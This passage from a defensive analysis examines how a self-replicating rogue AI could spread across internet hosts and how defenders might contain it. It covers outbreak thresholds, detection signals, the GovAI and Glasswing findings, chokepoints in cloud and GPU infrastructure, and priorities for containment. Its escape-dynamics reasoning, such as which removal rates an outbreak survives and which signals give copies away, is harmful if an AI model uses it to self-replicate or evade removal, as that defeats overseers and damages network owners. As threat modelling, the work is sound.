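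Defenders would also have more to notice. Halstead and Righetti point out that modern security systems look for unusual behaviour as well as known malicious code, so one machine scanning a network might set off an alarm. An AI that carries its weights would also cause large data transfers and heavy processor use. These signs help only if somebody is monitoring the device, and people rarely monitor TV boxes.

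Slow copying also changes the epidemic threshold. Suppose defenders remove copies at a constant rate, and each copy prepares one new machine at a time. If a copy has a probability *f* of finishing its next replica before someone removes it, it makes

*R* = *f*/(1 − *f*)

replicas on average. The outbreak therefore grows only if *f* is above one half. The table shows how many usable hosts that requires, again assuming ten random attempts per second across all IPv4 addresses.

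| Average time before removal | Hosts needed if copying takes 54 minutes | Hosts needed if copying takes 13 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 500 | 560 |
| 1 day | 5,400 | 30,000 |
| 4 hours | 50,000 | No number is enough |

The last entry has no counterpart among classic worms, which copied themselves almost instantly. If the average time before removal is less than about 1.44 times the copying time, the outbreak dies out no matter how many usable hosts there are, even if the AI has a perfect list of them. This limit is 78 minutes for the faster copier and 19 hours for the slower one.

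A few neglected machines can undo this. If owners removed nine in ten copies immediately but left the tenth running for ten days on average, *R* would still be about 1.8, assuming hosts are plentiful and each copy takes 13 hours to make another.

Internet providers could also slow copying by limiting the speed of large uploads to unfamiliar machines. At 5 megabits per second instead of 20, a 119-gigabyte model would take 53 hours to transfer, and defenders would have about three days to remove each copy. The limit would also slow people's backups, and a 4.5-gigabyte model would still transfer in two hours.

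### The GovAI study

The most detailed estimate of the danger from AI-assisted worms comes from Halstead and Righetti at GovAI, an AI governance research centre. They studied people who use AI to build worms that destroy or encrypt data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. They left out worms that build botnets and concentrated on worms that cannot rework their own code after release, so the Toronto worm would fall outside the study.

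Their analysis centres on the exploits they see as the main obstacle to such worms. They call an exploit "elite" if it needs no action by the user, lets an attacker run code remotely, gives at least administrator access, and works on more than ten million systems.

They divided possible attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiplied the probability that it could launch such a worm by the probability that somebody in it would want to. They combined the results into the chance of at least one attack in a year, then multiplied that by the likely damage. They compared a world without further AI progress with one in which an AI available to everyone, with no safeguards, let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months.

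Many of the numbers come from a small survey conducted before Claude Mythos. It had 21 respondents in July and August 2025 and 17 in the following December and January. Thirteen in each round were forecasters with strong records, so only eight in the first round and four in the second were cybersecurity experts.

In the scenario with more capable AI, the median expert gave a 41 per cent chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, about 3.5 times the figure without more capable AI. The median forecaster gave 15 per cent, a threefold rise. Halstead and Righetti conclude from the respondents' direct estimates that the risk would rise roughly three- to fivefold. Using their own model, they estimate that the first major attack would add $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage.

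The size of the increase is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts. Halstead and Righetti say the respondents' estimates of total yearly damage without better AI are implausible, since they were about ten times what one would expect from history. There is also little history to compare against, because only two worms of this kind have caused at least $1 billion of damage since 2009, and both used exploits from the same leak. The respondents had also read a shortened draft of the study, which may have made them more likely to agree that exploits were the bottleneck.

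The survey also asked about two ways of releasing such a model more safely. One kept it on the company's servers, with safeguards against misuse. The other gave vetted defenders four months with it before anyone could download it. The median expert and forecaster thought both would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Some expected skilled attackers to get around the safeguards, and some thought an eventual open release would cancel much of the benefit of the defenders' head start.

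The head start carries over best to a rogue AI, because having fewer vulnerable devices slows any attacker. Safeguards carry over less well. They can stop a criminal or a smaller AI from using a company's model for an attack, but they do little if the dangerous model is already running elsewhere.

The damage estimates hardly apply, since a replicator needs the machines it takes over to keep working. Estimates of human attackers' willingness can't predict whether an AI would spread on its own initiative. The exploit bottleneck applies only in part, because the Toronto worm spread through known flaws and bad passwords. An elite exploit would still help a rogue AI greatly. If it worked on ten million machines with public IPv4 addresses, one address in 430 would be vulnerable, and a copy making ten attempts per second would find one about every 43 seconds. Hardware and copying would then limit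 the spread much more than the search for vulnerable machines.

Halstead and Righetti expect models with much better hacking skills to raise the risk for two weeks to three months after release. AI can help attackers write exploits and help defenders write patches, but it does less to get patches installed. They think owners of widely used software probably install 90 per cent of patches within half a month to three months, which implies that the number of uninstalled patches halves about every 5 to 27 days. In the longer run, developers could use AI to remove flaws before releasing their software. They expect that benefit to begin after six to twelve months, as new versions replace old ones.

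### AI on the defenders' side

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a large trial of the head start. In April 2026, the company gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June.

The partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true effect is at least five times larger. There is no known public total for how many of these flaws the partners have fixed, but Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

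The record is more complete for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes the count at each stage:

| Stage, up to 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, some without an outside check | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |
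| Patches installed by users | No known count |

By November, maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the reported flaws, up from 6 per cent in May, when eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reported 97 patches for 1,596 disclosures. Some of the newest reports had only just reached them, but many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down.

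Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck is more critical. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 of them added since September. The ledger gives details of a flaw only after its disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the gap between 217 and 629.

Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94 per cent of the checked findings were real, because the ledger contains more than 1,600 duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the percentage counts flaws as real even if somebody had already reported them or the maintainer is unlikely to fix them. It therefore doesn't measure whether the findings were useful.

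Anthropic labels a flaw a duplicate when it matches another of its own findings, though Garrity takes the duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws first. The duplicates may be good news for defenders, because if similar models tend to find the same flaws, defenders who search first will remove more of what an attacker's model would find. Attackers who use different models or methods would find fewer of the same flaws.

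Unchecked reports can leave maintainers to do the checking. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. AI can write patches too, but The Hacker News notes that these sometimes introduce new risks.

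Attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Garrity traced to Anthropic. Garrity thinks this weakens the warnings of danger, but the figure would also be low if maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them.

None of these counts measures how far the density of vulnerable devices has fallen. One flaw in a program on ten million machines helps a worm spread more than a thousand flaws in programs that few people run, and most flaws would not let a worm in. A patch for open-source code doesn't protect a TV box whose maker never sends updates. Glasswing could help most with programs that update themselves, such as browsers, and with servers run by large companies.

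Other programmes also fund this work. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in free use of the company's models to secure open-source software. Finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them, so paying maintainers and building automatic updates may now protect more machines than another scan would.

### Chokepoints special to AI

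Once released, a worm needs only more vulnerable machines to spread. An AI also needs model weights and powerful processors, which a fairly small number of organisations supply.

**Model companies** can switch off a model that exists only on their own servers. According to eWeek, a US government directive forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model worldwide in 2026. They can also block dangerous requests. In a test of Claude Opus 5.5 described by The Hacker News, safeguards blocked all 50 hacking tasks for ordinary users, 46 for vetted defenders and none for approved teams that attack systems to test their security. Neither control works on a copy of the model's weights that somebody else already has.

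Model-hosting sites could suspend downloads of a model that was spreading. Some of Palisade's agents downloaded their weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the previous machine. Without Hugging Face, they would have had to send the files between infected machines, often over slower connections. Suspending downloads would slow copying but would not stop the outbreak, since other sites and private computers hold copies of popular models. Nobody appears to have tested how quickly the main sites could act together.

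**Cloud providers** are in a stronger position because they know who pays for each server, can measure its use and can shut it down without the customer's help. One stolen cloud login could give a rogue AI as much computing power as a million TV boxes. Billing alerts and quick checks on unusual accounts may therefore prevent more harm than cleaning hundreds of thousands of boxes.

Owners of GPU clusters are easier to find and warn than owners of cameras, and securing their machines takes far more computing power away from an AI. But warnings may not be enough, since many Ray servers were still exposed about two years after the risk became public. GPUs on these clusters are normally busy, so owners need to know which jobs are running as well as how heavily the GPUs are used.

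### Extreme options

If an AI had already spread around the world, governments might consider much more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, examines three: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI that would hunt the rogue one. Vermeer chose these because a government could in principle carry them out quickly and alone. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that RAND found none reliable and warned of catastrophic side effects.

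A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere produces a pulse that can damage electronics over a vast area. The pulse would also damage power grids, hospitals and the equipment that defenders need. Another nuclear power might mistake the explosion for an attack and retaliate. Copies of the AI outside the affected area would keep running.

Shutting down the internet would stop copies of the AI from reaching new networks, but infected machines would keep running, and owners would have no easy way to download patches for vulnerable ones. The AI could still spread inside company networks, and it could resume spreading everywhere when connections returned. Payments and many public services would also fail. The internet has no single off switch, and Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* calls shutting down even large parts of it "no small challenge". Cutting off one heavily infected network for a few hours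 is far more practical, and network operators already do this.

A self-spreading AI built to hunt down a rogue one would have the same problem as Welchia, the worm written to remove Blaster. It could catch up only by searching for devices more aggressively, which would overload the same networks. Its makers would also have to be sure they could stop it afterwards.

Governments might also take time to understand what they were facing. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants playing senior American officials responded to a global cyberattack and learned only about a week into the game that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. In a week, an outbreak that doubled every three days would grow about fivefold. One that doubled every nine and a half hours could have taken most of 10,000 usable hosts. Network operators can cut off infected machines before anyone knows who or what is responsible,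 so the faster measures should not be delayed until then.

### Which measures to put first

The best measure depends on whether the AI spends more time finding hosts or copying itself to them. Suppose there are 23,000 usable hosts, copying takes 54 minutes, and copies survive for ten days on average. With random search, each generation takes about 6.1 hours. Halving the number of usable hosts lengthens that to 11.3 hours, while doubling the copying time lengthens it only to 7.0 hours. With a good list of targets, the AI spends little time searching, so each generation takes about 54 minutes. Doubling the copying time then doubles that, while halving the number of hosts barely changes it.

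| What limits the spread | First priority | Next | Least useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: usable hosts are hard to find | Take exposed services off the internet and fix weak logins | Detect and limit scanning | Slow down large transfers |
| Copying: the AI has a good target list | Detect and cut off copies within hours | Limit large transfers and suspicious model downloads | Reduce the number of usable hosts slightly |
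| Hardware: few vulnerable devices can run the model | Secure GPU clusters and cloud accounts | Secure PCs with large graphics cards | Clean cameras and routers one by one |
| Removal: copies barely replace those that defenders remove | Find and clean copies faster, and fix the way in | Reduce the number of usable hosts | Slow down copying, if it takes far less time than search |

For the models and devices of late 2026, securing GPU servers is probably the most important measure. The open model that completed Zhou and Freeman's whole replication cycle needs several datacentre GPUs, so securing these servers both reduces the AI's computing power and makes its next host harder to find. Fast detection is the second most important, because it works whichever weakness the AI used. If small models become able to complete the cycle, securing PCs and eventually TV boxes will matter more, and defenders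 will have many more machines to protect.
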